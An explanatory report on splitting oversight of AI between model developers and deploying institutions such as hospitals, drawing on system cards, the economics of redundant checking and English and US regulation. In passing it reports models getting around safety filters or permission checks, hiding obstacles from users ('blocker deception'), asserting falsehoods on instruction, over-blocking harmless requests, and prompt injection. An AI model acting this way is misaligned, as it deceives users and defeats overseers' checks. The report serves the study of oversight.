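# Splitting Oversight of AI Between the Deploying Institution and the Model Developer

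## What the developer and the deploying institution each oversee

Hospitals, banks and government agencies mostly buy access to advanced AI models from the companies that made them, or buy products that other companies have built on those models. Oversight then falls to two organisations. The *developer* trains the model, tests it, updates it and decides how it behaves. Its *central safety team* runs the tests before release, sets the rules for use and watches for misuse. The *deploying institution* is the hospital, bank, agency or firm that uses the model and answers to the people affected. Its *local review board* approves, monitors and withdraws AI tools.

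Hospital discharge summaries are a good example of how the developer and the deploying institution each oversee AI. A hospital writes a discharge summary when a patient goes home. It gives the diagnosis, the treatment, which medicines to take or stop, and who should see the patient next. The family doctor may have little other information to work from. Suppose a hospital buys a tool that drafts these summaries from the patient's electronic record. The hospital's health-record vendor built the tool on a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models available), and the model runs on a cloud company's servers. A hospital doctor reads, corrects and signs each draft. The vendor and the cloud host are *intermediaries*, companies between the developer and the institution.

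### Inside the developer

Suppose the model is one of Anthropic's Claude models. The central safety team starts by testing it before release, and the developer publishes the results in a *system card*, a report on the model's tests, limits and safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, staff judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. They also judged, with some uncertainty, that it could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. They measured its hacking skill, its handling of harmful requests, and its resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. They also monitored its use inside the company, and in fewer than 0.01% of completions they caught it getting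 around safety filters or permission checks to finish a user's task.

Anthropic ran most of these tests itself, though outsiders do some. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, tested the successor, Mythos 5.2, before release for its ability to carry out AI research. Anthropic supplied the model access and information that METR used. METR drafted a summary, let Anthropic review and edit it, and then approved the final version. This provides some outside scrutiny, but it was not fully independent and did not cover medicine.

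The Mythos 5.1 system card runs past two hundred pages, and about two of them cover healthcare. They report results on HealthBench, a set of simulated health conversations that graders score against criteria written by physicians, and on a version for professionals. A hospital that wants to know about discharge summaries has to look for indirect evidence in the rest of the card. Encouragingly, Mythos 5.1 invents inputs, or claims to have finished work it has not done, less often than earlier models. Less encouragingly, it declines to answer factual questions from memory less often than Mythos 5, and so gives both more right answers and more wrong ones. Anthropic also notes, in a single sentence, that output quality varies by language. No system card can show how often a draft summary omits a medicine, because that depends on the vendor's product and the hospital's records.

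Other developers' system cards cover much the same topics. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has long sections on biological, chemical and cyber capabilities and on AI that improves itself. It also has a section on "blocker deception", where a model does not tell the user about an obstacle that stopped its work. This is more relevant to a hospital ward than most of what these documents cover, because a drafting tool will regularly be given records in which the last blood test result never arrived.

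The developer also sets a *usage policy*, which governs what customers may do with the model. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026 according to the tracking site ConductAtlas, covers customers who reach Claude through cloud providers and resellers, as well as the end users of products that contain it, so it binds both the vendor and the hospital. Anthropic forbids some uses outright and treats others as high-risk, including diagnosing a condition and starting, stopping or adjusting a medicine. A qualified person with authority to change a high-risk recommendation must review it before anyone delivers it to the patient or acts on it. The patient must also be told that AI had a part in it.

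Whether a discharge summary falls under these rules is not entirely clear. Anthropic exempts internal drafting and summarisation when the output is not itself the recommendation that someone delivers, and it exempts carrying out a decision that a person has already made. A draft that restates the doctor's own medication plan therefore looks exempt, but one that supplies a plausible dose where the plan gives none does not, at least once it goes home with the patient. The answer depends on what the hospital does with the text, which Anthropic's staff are badly placed to know. The rule has also changed since a 2025 update, which applied the high-risk requirements only to consumer-facing output and left out dealings between businesses, so a hospital or vendor that last read the policy then may be relying on the wrong version.

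Anthropic enforces other limits in the product itself, through built-in refusals. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model with two sets of safeguards. Fable, the general release, has filters that block risky tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos relaxes them for vetted organisations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the next version. Such filters sometimes block harmless requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. A hospital that treats poisonings has reason to check whether summarising a case triggers the filter, and to check again later, because one decision by the developer can change the tool's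 behaviour in every hospital that uses it.

Once the model is in use, the central team watches for misuse. Anthropic's Safeguards Team runs detection systems and can warn a customer or slow, suspend or end its access. When customers use GPT-6 Astra with tools, OpenAI also monitors for signs that the model itself is misbehaving. Both companies are looking for conduct that stands out, so they are unlikely to catch a discharge summary that leaves out a blood thinner but otherwise looks normal.

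Developers update models quickly, and they test updates as well as new models. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, ten weeks after the card for 5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report on an October update, has sections on health, hallucinations and cases that users had flagged, so users' complaints do reach the tests in some form. Access to a model can also end abruptly. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a page in a software vendor's documentation, Anthropic suspended access to both models on 12 June 2026 after a US government export-control directive. A hospital whose tool depended on Fable 5 would have stopped receiving drafts that day, or received them from another model that its vendor had substituted.

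### Inside the hospital

The local review board's work starts when a department wants the tool. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026) reviews frameworks for hospital AI from 2019 to 2024 and identifies the recurring steps. Duke University Health System runs one of these frameworks, ABCDS (CDS stands for clinical decision support). It sets checkpoints throughout a tool's life, any of which can stop the tool from going further, and it covered 52 models when its designers published it. Cary, Russell and colleagues (2026), several of whom are at Duke, give a similar sequence in *Bridging the governance gap in health artificial intelligence* for hospitals still setting up a process.

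At intake the department explains how staff do the job now, what the tool should improve and what would count as success. It might choose fewer late summaries or fewer hours of typing, though neither would show that the summaries are better. The board, which in Cary and colleagues' scheme includes nurses, doctors, data scientists, compliance staff and patients' representatives, then enters the tool in a registry and gives it a risk level. The discharge tool is hard to rate because a board will review it lightly if it treats the tool as clerical software whose output a doctor always signs, but more closely if it considers that an elderly patient could go home on the wrong dose. National guidance does not settle the rating. Cary and colleagues point out that the National Academy of Medicine's 2025 code of conduct for health AI gives principles but leaves each hospital to define its own procedures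 and decision rights.

*Local validation* comes next. It means testing the tool on the institution's own data and workflow, before or during use. Hussein and colleagues illustrate the need for it with an example from older, narrow predictive models. In one widely used public set of medical images, 80% of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube in place, so a model could score well by detecting the tube. Applying that lesson to a frontier model is an assumption, though it seems a fairly safe one. A tool that drafts well from one hospital's tidy notes may do worse at another hospital where staff paste yesterday's note into today's.

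The board would first run the discharge tool on past admissions and have clinicians compare the drafts with the records. Then it would run the tool on current patients without showing the output to anyone on the ward. If the results are still good, the board would approve the tool, train the doctors who will use it and open a channel for reporting errors.

Cary and colleagues suggest monitoring reviews at 30 and 90 days and every quarter after that, to track differences between patient groups, the burden on staff, and drift, meaning gradual change in the data or the results. Their main performance measures, discrimination and calibration, are again designed for predictive tools. Discrimination is how well a risk score separates patients who fall ill from those who do not, and calibration is whether a predicted risk of 20% comes true about 20% of the time. A discharge summary has no risk score,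 so the board has to devise its own measures, such as the number of missing medicines or invented findings, or the minutes of editing per draft.

The review timetable is also a problem. A hospital that went live with Fable 5.1 on the day of its system card would have reached its 90-day review three weeks after 5.2 came out. If the vendor had changed models by then, the board would be averaging results from two different tools, perhaps without knowing it.

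The board has full power only over withdrawal, since it can switch the tool off. It depends on the vendor and the developer to repair the model, and it may also lack the staff for much of the other oversight work. Hussein and colleagues found that existing frameworks mostly assume a large academic health system and pay less attention to evaluating outside products than to developing algorithms. A hospital that buys all its models needs more guidance on evaluation than on development.

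Banks call the equivalent work *model risk management*, which means inventorying, validating and monitoring the models they rely on. Its core is independent model validation, in which staff who did not build the model test it and can object to its use. In a government agency, an AI governance board of senior officials is usually responsible for the equivalent work.

### Who knows what

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that nobody in such a chain has a complete picture. Developers know their models' limits and failure modes but not how people will use them. The institutions know the use, and may be ignorant of failures that someone further up has already found. Applied to the discharge tool, the division looks roughly like this:

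| | Knows | Does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How it trained the model; the failures its testers found; patterns of behaviour across many customers | The patients; the ward's routine; who acts on the summary, and what an error does to them |
| Health-record vendor | The instructions it gives the model; which parts of the record the model receives; complaints from its other hospitals | How the developer trained the model; what happens after the doctor signs |
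| Hospital | Its patients, its workflow and the consequences of a mistake | The training; unpublished test results; whether other hospitals see the same fault |

Contracts determine how much of the right-hand column each party can ask the others to fill in. The law divides duties separately.

Discussions of "two layers" tend to leave out the vendor. The vendor chooses the model version, selects the notes that go into it, writes the standing instructions (the system prompt) and designs the screen on which the doctor reads the draft. Any of these choices can introduce a fault after the developer has finished its tests. For instance, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 goes along more often than other recent Claude models with system prompts that ask it to assert things it knows to be false, when it judges the harm to be low. If a vendor's template has every draft end with a statement that staff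 have gone over the medicines with the patient, the hospital may receive that statement even when it is false.

If the vendor runs its own tests and the cloud host adds its own filters and logs, two layers of oversight become three or four. There can also be fewer independent layers when one company fills several roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) builds a dataset of about 9,700 organisations from public documents and describes a network more than a chain, in which a cloud provider may also train models and distribute applications. A hospital that buys from such a company may count three layers of checking above its own, even though the same management is responsible for all three.

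More layers also mean more handovers. Reed and colleagues (who use "deployer" for the intermediary, whereas the EU's AI Act uses it for the institution) give several reasons why knowledge of a risk does not reach the user. Companies may keep it confidential, or they may not realise that they have created the risk. The risk may also arise only from the way the parts interact, and so not exist until the institution switches the product on.

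An *information asymmetry* exists when one side knows something the other needs to judge the risk. Suppose that after an update the drafts begin to mix up two drugs with similar names, and eleven hospitals each report a case or two. The developer, or the vendor, can see a pattern across the reports, but each hospital sees only its own isolated errors, which a doctor caught, and so has no reason to suspend the tool.

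An *oversight gap* is a risk that neither side checks, often because each believes the other does. Suppose the vendor passes only the last five days of notes to the model to keep summaries short. The summary for a patient who stayed three weeks then omits why a heart medicine was stopped on day four. The developer tested the model on the text it received, which it summarises faithfully. The hospital's board validated the tool on a sample of ordinary admissions, most of them under five days, and assumed that someone upstream had dealt with long ones.

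A *shared blind spot* is a fault that both sides look for and miss for the same reason. The developer and the hospital both test for false statements by comparing the draft with the patient's record, so neither test catches an error in the record itself. If a nurse entered a penicillin allergy in the wrong patient's record and every later note copied it, a draft that repeated the allergy would pass both tests. It would also pass a vendor's check that used the same method.

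## When two overseers catch more than one: the theory

A hospital's review is worth adding to the developer's if it catches faults that the developer missed. How many of these it catches depends on how often each side misses a fault and whether the two sides tend to miss the same ones.

### The arithmetic of a second check

Let *p* be the share of faults that the developer misses, and *q* the share that the deploying institution would miss if it checked them all. The share that gets past both, *P*, is

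P = pq + r√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

Here *r* is the correlation between the two sides' misses. It is zero when the hospital is equally likely to miss a fault whether or not the developer missed it, and positive when each side is more likely to miss faults that the other misses. The formula is a rearrangement of the definition of correlation. If each side's result for a fault is scored 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, the covariance of the two sides' scores is P − pq, and their standard deviations are √(p(1−p)) and √(q(1−q)). Dividing the covariance by the product of the standard deviations gives *r*.

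Suppose the discharge-summary tool has 100 faults. The rates below are illustrative, not measurements.

| Situation | p | q | r | Faults that reach patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | 0.2 | – | – | 20 |
| Both check, unrelated misses | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 6 |
| Both check, correlated misses | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | about 11.5 |
| Hospital relaxes | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | about 18 |
| Both relax | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | about 31 |

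A modest correlation nearly doubles the number of faults that get through. If the hospital also relaxes, its review process stops only about two faults in a hundred from reaching patients. If both relax, more faults reach patients than with one diligent overseer, whether that is the developer (20 faults) or the hospital (30). The last four rows could all describe the same arrangement on paper, with the same committees and forms.

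Correlation can also easily lead a hospital to overrate its own review. Of the 20 faults that the developer let through, the hospital misses 6 (30%) in the unrelated case but 11.5 (about 57%) in the correlated case. A board that measured its skill on an ordinary mix of faults would expect to miss 30% even in the correlated case.

The two sides' misses can be correlated because they share a method, as when both compare drafts with a record that is itself wrong. Misses can also be correlated between organisationally independent teams, because some faults are harder to find than others. Say 80 of the 100 faults are easy and 20 are hard. The developer misses 10% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones, and the hospital misses 20% and 70%. The overall miss rates are still 20% and 30%, but 10 faults now get past both, instead of the 6 expected if the misses were statistically independent. More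 than 8 of those 10 are hard ones.

The correlation can also be negative. If the hospital is especially good at finding what the developer tends to miss, fewer than 6 faults get through, and at these miss rates none would get through if r were about −0.33. This is the best argument for having two overseers with different knowledge. NHS records and experiments with pairs of AI models offer some evidence of how large r is in practice.

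### Why effort falls when two sides share the job

The miss rates depend partly on how much each side chooses to spend on checking. Economists use the term moral hazard for people's tendency to take less care when others bear part of the consequences. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmström (1981; journal version 1982) analysed this problem among several people who produce one joint result.

Suppose the developer could run a check that costs £6,000 and prevents £10,000 of expected losses. If the developer and the hospital split losses evenly, the developer saves only £5,000 by running the check, so it skips it. The hospital would skip an equally good check for the same reason. If the developer bore 70% of losses instead, it would run its check, but the hospital, bearing 30%, would still skip its own. For both to run every worthwhile check, each would have to bear the full loss, and their shares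 would add up to 200%.

*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of notes on Holmström's article, gives the full proof. It assumes that nobody can observe an individual's effort, only the joint result, that each member cares only about their own reward and effort, and that the members divide the whole result among themselves. Under these conditions, no way of sharing the result makes everyone choose the efficient effort. Holmström's remedy is to bring in an outsider who administers rewards or penalties that don't add up to the result. A regulator that fined the developer and the hospital each for the whole of a harm would be such an outsider.

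The assumptions fit AI oversight imperfectly. Test records can show which side skipped a check, which makes it possible to penalise only that side. Doctors also have a reason to be careful whatever the contract says, because they care about their patients. But patients bear much of the loss, so the developer and the hospital may together bear well under 100% of it. Their incentives could then be weaker than those of Holmström's team.

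*Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) applies similar reasoning to people who look for errors. Each checker works independently, bears the burden of their own effort, and suffers the full penalty if everyone misses an error. Cheng proves that each checker's miss rate rises as the team grows, because a colleague may catch what they miss. Some of this reduction in effort is sensible, since two checkers need not each be as thorough as one working alone.

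Whether adding a checker makes the team as a whole worse depends on the marginal cost of checking, meaning the cost of lowering the miss rate a little further. An extra checker makes the system safer if a 1% rise in a checker's miss rate cuts that cost by more than 1%, and less safe if it cuts the cost by less. At the borderline, a checker who would miss 20% of faults alone is replaced by two who each miss about 45%, so 20% still get through and the hospital pays for a second review that has no effect. Cheng also assumes that the checkers' misses are unrelated. If the same two checkers' misses had a correlation of 0.3, about 27% of faults would get through.

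Varian finds in *System Reliability and Free Riding* that when a system's reliability depends on the sum of everyone's effort, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work and the others do none. If one party moves first and the other can see what it did, reliability is the same as or lower than when they choose at the same time. Here the developer moves first, and if the hospital has more at stake relative to its costs, the developer can do nothing and leave the work to the hospital. These all-or-nothing results need strong assumptions: one side's effort is a perfect substitute for the other's, costs rise in proportion to effort, and each side knows the other's stakes. The real effect is probably milder, because the developer can't inspect a ward and the hospital can't inspect the training, so neither can fully substitute for the other.

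Varian separates this from "weakest link" cases, in which the lowest effort determines the result. Patient confidentiality is one such case, because a leak at either company exposes the record. A second organisation provides no backup and adds another place where the data can leak.

Liability law can restore some of the effort. Steven Shavell, whose economic analysis of accidents Varian draws on, studied cases in which both the injurer and the victim can take precautions. If the injurer always pays in full, the victim has no financial reason to be careful. A hospital would be in roughly that position if a developer promised to cover all its losses. Under a negligence rule, a court sets a standard of care and a party that falls below it pays. Each side then does best by meeting the standard as long as the other does. But the court has to know the right standard and establish what each side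 did, which is hard when the evidence is spread over three or four companies.

A safety rule placed on the wrong company can make a product less safe. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it. In the hospital example, the specialist is the health-record vendor. The two companies share revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product. With equal costs and an even revenue split, their equations give a safety level of 0.50 without regulation, and each company contributes half of it. If a regulator makes the vendor alone responsible for the product reaching 0.38, the developer cuts its contribution to zero because it knows the vendor must make up the difference, and the vendor raises safety only to 0.38.

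Laufer and colleagues prove that such a floor exists for any split that gives both companies a share. They also show that floors on both can work well. Requiring 0.5 from the developer and 1.0 from the finished product doubles the product's safety and raises each company's profit by a third, because each can count on the other to do its part. But the model treats safety as a single number that a regulator can measure and that customers pay for, whereas a hospital buying a drafting tool can't easily see how often it will leave out a blood thinner.

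Scott Sagan, a political scientist, reached a related conclusion about guards at nuclear sites. In his 2004 article, *Problem of Redundancy Problem*, he warns that adding security forces can increase the risk they are supposed to reduce. He describes three ways this can happen. An added part may introduce a fault that brings down the whole system, as an extra aircraft engine adds another chance of fire. People may shirk because they expect others to act. They may also overcompensate, taking larger risks because they feel better protected. A hospital would overcompensate if it extended the drafting tool from routine admissions to complicated ones because it had two layers of review.

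Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's hypotheses in a computer simulation. As managers hired more guards, security first improved and then declined, because more recruits meant more chances for infiltrators while the capacity to supervise recruits stayed fixed. Shirking wasted effort and made the infiltration problem worse. Overcompensation alone did not make security decline, but it left the system more vulnerable to a decline. Because the simulation was built on Sagan's hypotheses, it shows that the mechanisms are coherent but gives little evidence of how common they are. Ghaffarzadegan also reports that Yellman thought Sagan overstated the pitfalls, and that Apostolakis doubted that extra guards count as redundancy at all, since one guard alone may not be able to do the whole job.

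Apostolakis's objection applies with some force to AI. A hospital can't repeat the developer's tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons, and the developer can't watch how doctors edit drafts. Much of what people call two layers of oversight is a division of labour in which each fault gets at most one check. The formula for joint misses applies only where both sides look for the same fault.

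### What a second veto costs

Overseers also reject things that are fine. In 1986, the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two ways of organising fallible reviewers. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, it goes ahead if any one reviewer approves it. A hierarchy approves fewer bad projects than a polyarchy but also rejects more good ones.

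A discharge tool needs approval from both the developer and the hospital, which makes the arrangement a hierarchy. Suppose the developer wrongly rejects 10% of good tools and the hospital wrongly rejects 20%, independently of each other. Then 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of good tools are approved and 28% are rejected. A polyarchy, in which either side's approval is enough, would reject only 2%. But if the two sides wrongly approve bad tools at the miss rates used earlier, 20% and 30%, a polyarchy would approve 44% of bad tools, while a hierarchy would approve 6%.

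Whether a second veto is worth adding depends on what is at stake. Suppose again that 80 of 100 proposed tools are good and 20 are bad. Adding the hospital's veto to the developer's blocks about 3 more bad tools, but also about 14 more good ones. That is worthwhile if a bad tool does more than about five times as much harm as a good tool does good, which may well be true for drug doses but probably isn't for a tool that formats letters. This supports matching the depth of review to the risk, as Duke and other hospitals try to do.

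The calculation assumes fixed error rates and a single yes-or-no decision. In later work on fallible organisations, Sah (1991) says he concentrates on human error and sets most other considerations aside. Incentives also matter here, because a reviewer who can veto but gets no credit for a good approval has reason to refuse too often. In practice, a board can also send a tool back for changes or limit it to one ward, which saves some of the good tools that a flat refusal would lose.

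### Many hands and short sight

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands" in 1980, writing about public officials. When many people contribute to a result, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Helen Nissenbaum extended the idea to computer systems in 1996, because groups build software, often with other people's components. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) revisits her analysis and concludes that societies are just as vulnerable now, with more at stake.

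*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) argues that AI services make the problem harder, because the hands now belong to separate organisations that may not know of one another. The paper uses the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what each organisation can see. A company generally knows its direct partners and perhaps their partners, but it may know nothing beyond that. The hospital knows its record vendor and may know which developer supplies the model, but it may not know that the vendor sends the notes through another firm's software first.

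Seeing the other organisation is also not enough, because assessing risk requires knowledge of both the model and its use. Cobbe and colleagues point out that often no one has both. *Position is Power* (2025) gives an example specific to language models: each organisation in the chain can add its own system prompt, but it sees only the prompts it added. If the vendor tells the model to keep summaries short and the hospital's template tells it to include every change of medicine, each instruction looks reasonable to the organisation that wrote it, and neither organisation sees that the two conflict.

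Holmström's result depends on nobody being able to tell who fell short, and a short horizon makes that assumption realistic. Faults are also technically hard to trace. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, note that different inputs to an AI system can lead to the same output, so investigators can't always work back from a bad result to its source. They add that AI supply chains lack the modularity and redundancy that help people in other industries isolate a failed part. An engineer can remove a suspect part from a pump and test it, but a medicine may be missing from a draft because of the model, the prompt, the selection of notes or all three together.

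Cobbe and colleagues conclude that risk management approaches are arguably unsuitable for these chains, which seems too strong. The horizon depends partly on what companies choose to disclose, and Cobbe and colleagues suggest ways to extend it, including checking who a provider's customers are, tracking data between organisations and monitoring for misuse. They warn that customer checks and monitoring reach only a step or two along the chain, but in the discharge example that would take the developer as far as the hospital.

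### What each side is better placed to do

The theory supports giving some of the work to the developer. The developer has access to the model's training and specialists whom few hospitals could hire. It can run an expensive test once, whereas 500 hospitals testing separately would each have to pay for it. When it finds a fault in the model, it can correct the fault for all of them. But a bad update also reaches every hospital, and if they all rely on the developer's tests, they will all overlook the same fault.

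The hospital knows the context better than the developer does. Its staff know that the cardiology ward records medicine changes on a separate form, and that many of the ward's patients go home to carers who speak little English. The hospital is also independent of the developer's sales, though not perfectly neutral. If it has paid for a tool and promised its board savings, it has its own reasons to find that the tool works. It also owes a duty to its patients, who can complain to it and sue it but may never have heard of the developer.

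Reed and colleagues would leave the institution primarily responsible but give others in the chain duties that match their contribution, their knowledge and their ability to prevent the harm. This fits the economics fairly well, because it gives each task to whoever can do it most cheaply and reduces the overlap that might lead both sides to relax. It is weakest at the boundaries between duties, where a strict division removes the backup. For a fault that could kill someone, such as a wrong dose of insulin, it is sensible to pay for two checks even if each side then works a little less hard.

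### Telling a useful second layer from a nominal one

Having a review board is weak evidence that overseers are catching more faults. A better test would plant known faults, such as a deleted allergy or a doubled dose, and let both overseers look for them without seeing each other's results. Counting the faults caught by both, by only one and by neither gives p, q and r directly. The planted faults would have to include hard ones, because easy ones make any second overseer look redundant or any pair look excellent.

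Without planted faults, the two sides can use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many faults they both missed, but this works only if their misses are unrelated. If the developer finds 80 faults, the hospital finds 70, and 56 are on both lists, the standard estimate of the total is 80 × 70 / 56 = 100. If there were 100 faults but the misses had a correlation of 0.3, the overlap would be about 61.5, and the estimated total would fall to 91. The two sides would conclude that they had both missed fewer than 3 faults, when the true number was 11.5. A stronger correlation would lower their estimate further, even though they would both be missing more faults.

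Researchers need to test separately whether sharing oversight reduces each overseer's effort. They could tell some reviewers, chosen at random, that another team has already checked the tool, and see whether those reviewers find fewer faults. A hospital could compare how long its staff spend on testing before and after the developer publishes favourable results. Less testing would prove harm only if the miss rate on serious faults also rose, because the hospital may simply be cutting duplicate work.

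The value of a second review also depends on whether it brings in new information. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) explains that, in setting pay, an additional signal is valuable only if it reveals something about a person's conduct that the existing signal does not. His example is burglary insurance. If precautions affect whether a break-in happens but not how much the burglar takes, the size of the loss reveals nothing more about the precautions. By analogy, a hospital board that copies the system card's conclusions adds no information, however carefully it reads the card. It would add information if it found something the developer's tests could not have, such as omissions that occur only with one ward's notes.

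Someone then has to act on what the overseers find. The relevant records are how many serious faults the hospital reported, how many led to a repair, restriction or withdrawal, and how long that took. A board that has never refused a tool may be approving tools without scrutiny, or it may have received only good ones, and we can't tell which from its approval rate alone. A test of the board should include sound tools as well as faulty ones, because otherwise a board that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

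## What laws, supervisors and accreditors assign to each side

Whether anyone tests a tool or the people who oversee it depends partly on who is required to do so. The relevant parts of each set of rules are who must check the tool, who must report its faults and to whom, and who verifies that they did. Most legislators had two parties in mind, a maker and a user. In the discharge-summary example, the "maker" they regulate is usually the health-record vendor, and the model developer often has no duty.

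### England's paired safety standards

England has the clearest division, with a separate standard for each side. DCB0129 applies to companies that make health IT systems, and DCB0160 applies to the hospitals, GP practices and care providers that use them. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, a manufacturer must manage clinical risk in proportion to the danger, keep safety documentation and appoint a clinical safety officer. The organisation that uses the system must assess and manage the risks of using it. The standards date from 2009 and the current versions from 2018, several years before hospitals began drafting documents with language models.

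Each side's main document is a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the system is safe enough for its purpose. It rests on a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong and what reduces the risk. For the discharge tool, the vendor might list the hazard that a draft omits a stopped medicine, with the safeguard that the screen shows the medication list beside the draft. The vendor can give every customer the same safety case, but each hospital must then write its own because the safeguard may not work there. If night doctors sign summaries on a tablet that shows one panel at a time, they won't see the medication list beside the draft.

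Forty hospitals would produce forty local safety cases alongside the vendor's one. This division is efficient and assigns each check to the people with the relevant knowledge. But a hospital safety officer who starts from the vendor's hazard log will probably focus on the hazards already listed, so all forty hospitals could miss a hazard that the vendor did not foresee. Frequent updates also strain this arrangement. If the vendor adopted a new model every ten weeks, the interval between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, and each change needed a new local review, the forty hospitals would have to do about 200 reviews a year for this one tool.

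The manufacturer and its customers are supposed to exchange information. The manufacturer shares its safety case with customers and has to collect and review incident reports once the system is live. But no national body monitors whether each deployment has its two safety cases, and audits of NHS organisations have found many tools without them.

Two changes in the law could make the standards harder to ignore, though neither has done so yet. Health bodies originally had a duty to "have regard to" the standards, which means considering them and having a good reason to depart from them. A section of the Health and Care Act 2022 that came into force on 7 July 2025 changed the duty for information standards to "must comply". Since 5 February 2026, a section of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed IT providers to be required to comply as well. But NHS England explains that the 2018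 versions still carry the old duty, and that only future revisions are likely to use the new powers.

NHS England is reviewing both standards and accepts that they do not deal adequately with AI. Between January and July 2025 it held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers, safety officers and other experts. All the groups wanted the requirements to stay mandatory, as might be expected of people whose jobs involve applying them. But they found gaps in AI governance, the handling of interactions between complex systems, collaboration across organisations and monitoring after launch, and they consistently called the current ways of enforcing compliance insufficient.

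Even a well-enforced version would not cover the developer in the discharge example. The vendor is the manufacturer, so it must make the safety case for a product whose main component it did not train and can't inspect. A system card would help, but DCB0129 gives the vendor no right to more than the developer chooses to publish or agrees to supply.

### American hospitals

The United States has no equivalent pair of duties for hospitals and their suppliers. The closest thing to a national standard for hospitals' duties is a voluntary certification called Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, launched it in June 2026. The trade magazine 24x7 lists its five areas: governance, data management, reduction of risk and bias, monitoring and validation, and transparency and training.

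The Joint Commission assesses the organisation and does not certify products. Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026), a health law firm, notes that the programme also does not evaluate whether particular uses are appropriate. Two certified hospitals could therefore use the same faulty drafting tool. The certificate shows that a hospital has sound procedures, but not how many faults its local review board catches. The Coalition for Health AI, an industry group that worked with the Joint Commission on the underlying guidance, has published playbooks to help hospitals prepare. These cover oversight of outside vendors, among other topics, so hospitals seeking the certificate are at least prompted to question their vendors.

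A federal rule obliges some vendors to answer a few of these questions. Under HTI-1, which the US health department finalized at the end of 2023, vendors of certified health-record systems had to give users 31 items of information about their predictive tools, starting in January 2025. The items include the tool's purpose, uses it is unsuitable for, the data behind it, measures of its performance and how often the vendor updates it. Vendors also have to analyse and manage the tools' risks. For some items, such as testing on outside data, a vendor may report that it has no information. A hospital can then see that nobody has done the test, but the rule does not require anyone to do it.

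The department wrote the rule mainly with risk scores in mind. The rule's definition of a predictive tool is broad enough to include some language models, but it is debatable whether a program that drafts a summary supports a decision in the sense the rule requires. In December 2025 the department proposed removing these disclosure requirements, often called "model cards", as part of a wider cut in what it certifies. They still apply unless a final rule removes them.

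The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale, but in 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. To be excluded, the software must broadly present medical information and support a professional's decision, without analysing medical images or signals. The professional must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software that gives a single recommendation, instead of a list of options, as a device. The agency loosened its reading of the conditions in January 2026, and now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against such software where only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met.

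For exempt software, the doctor's opportunity to check the output replaces the FDA's review. A doctor with the record open could in principle trace every line of a discharge summary to its source, and that is enough for the exemption even if the doctor has twelve patients to send home before noon. The FDA can reasonably argue that reviewing every low-risk program would delay useful ones. But exempt software then has only one layer of oversight, when a patient might assume it has two. None of these three measures requires the hospital to test the tool on its own patients.

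### American banks

Banks have had written expectations about models for much longer. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk management that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) later adopted. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve published as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) and the OCC announced in *Model Risk Management* (Bulletin 2026-13). The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

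The agencies assign banks the job of checking the models they buy. They acknowledge that vendors may withhold code, data or methods as proprietary, but still call validation of vendor products an important part of managing the risk. Bank staff or outsiders can do the validation. According to the Federal Reserve's text, sound practice includes understanding how the vendor designed the model and what data it used, then monitoring whether the results stay accurate and fit for the bank's purpose. The guidance is addressed to banks, so it doesn't require vendors to supply the information banks need for these checks.

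The 2011 version was more demanding. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two, it told banks to obtain evidence from vendors about a model's development, validate the model independently, review it at least once a year and keep a contingency plan in case the vendor failed them. The new guidance sets no interval for validation and does not explicitly call for contingency plans. Such plans are meant for events like Anthropic's suspension of access to Claude Fable 5, on government orders, two months after the new guidance appeared.

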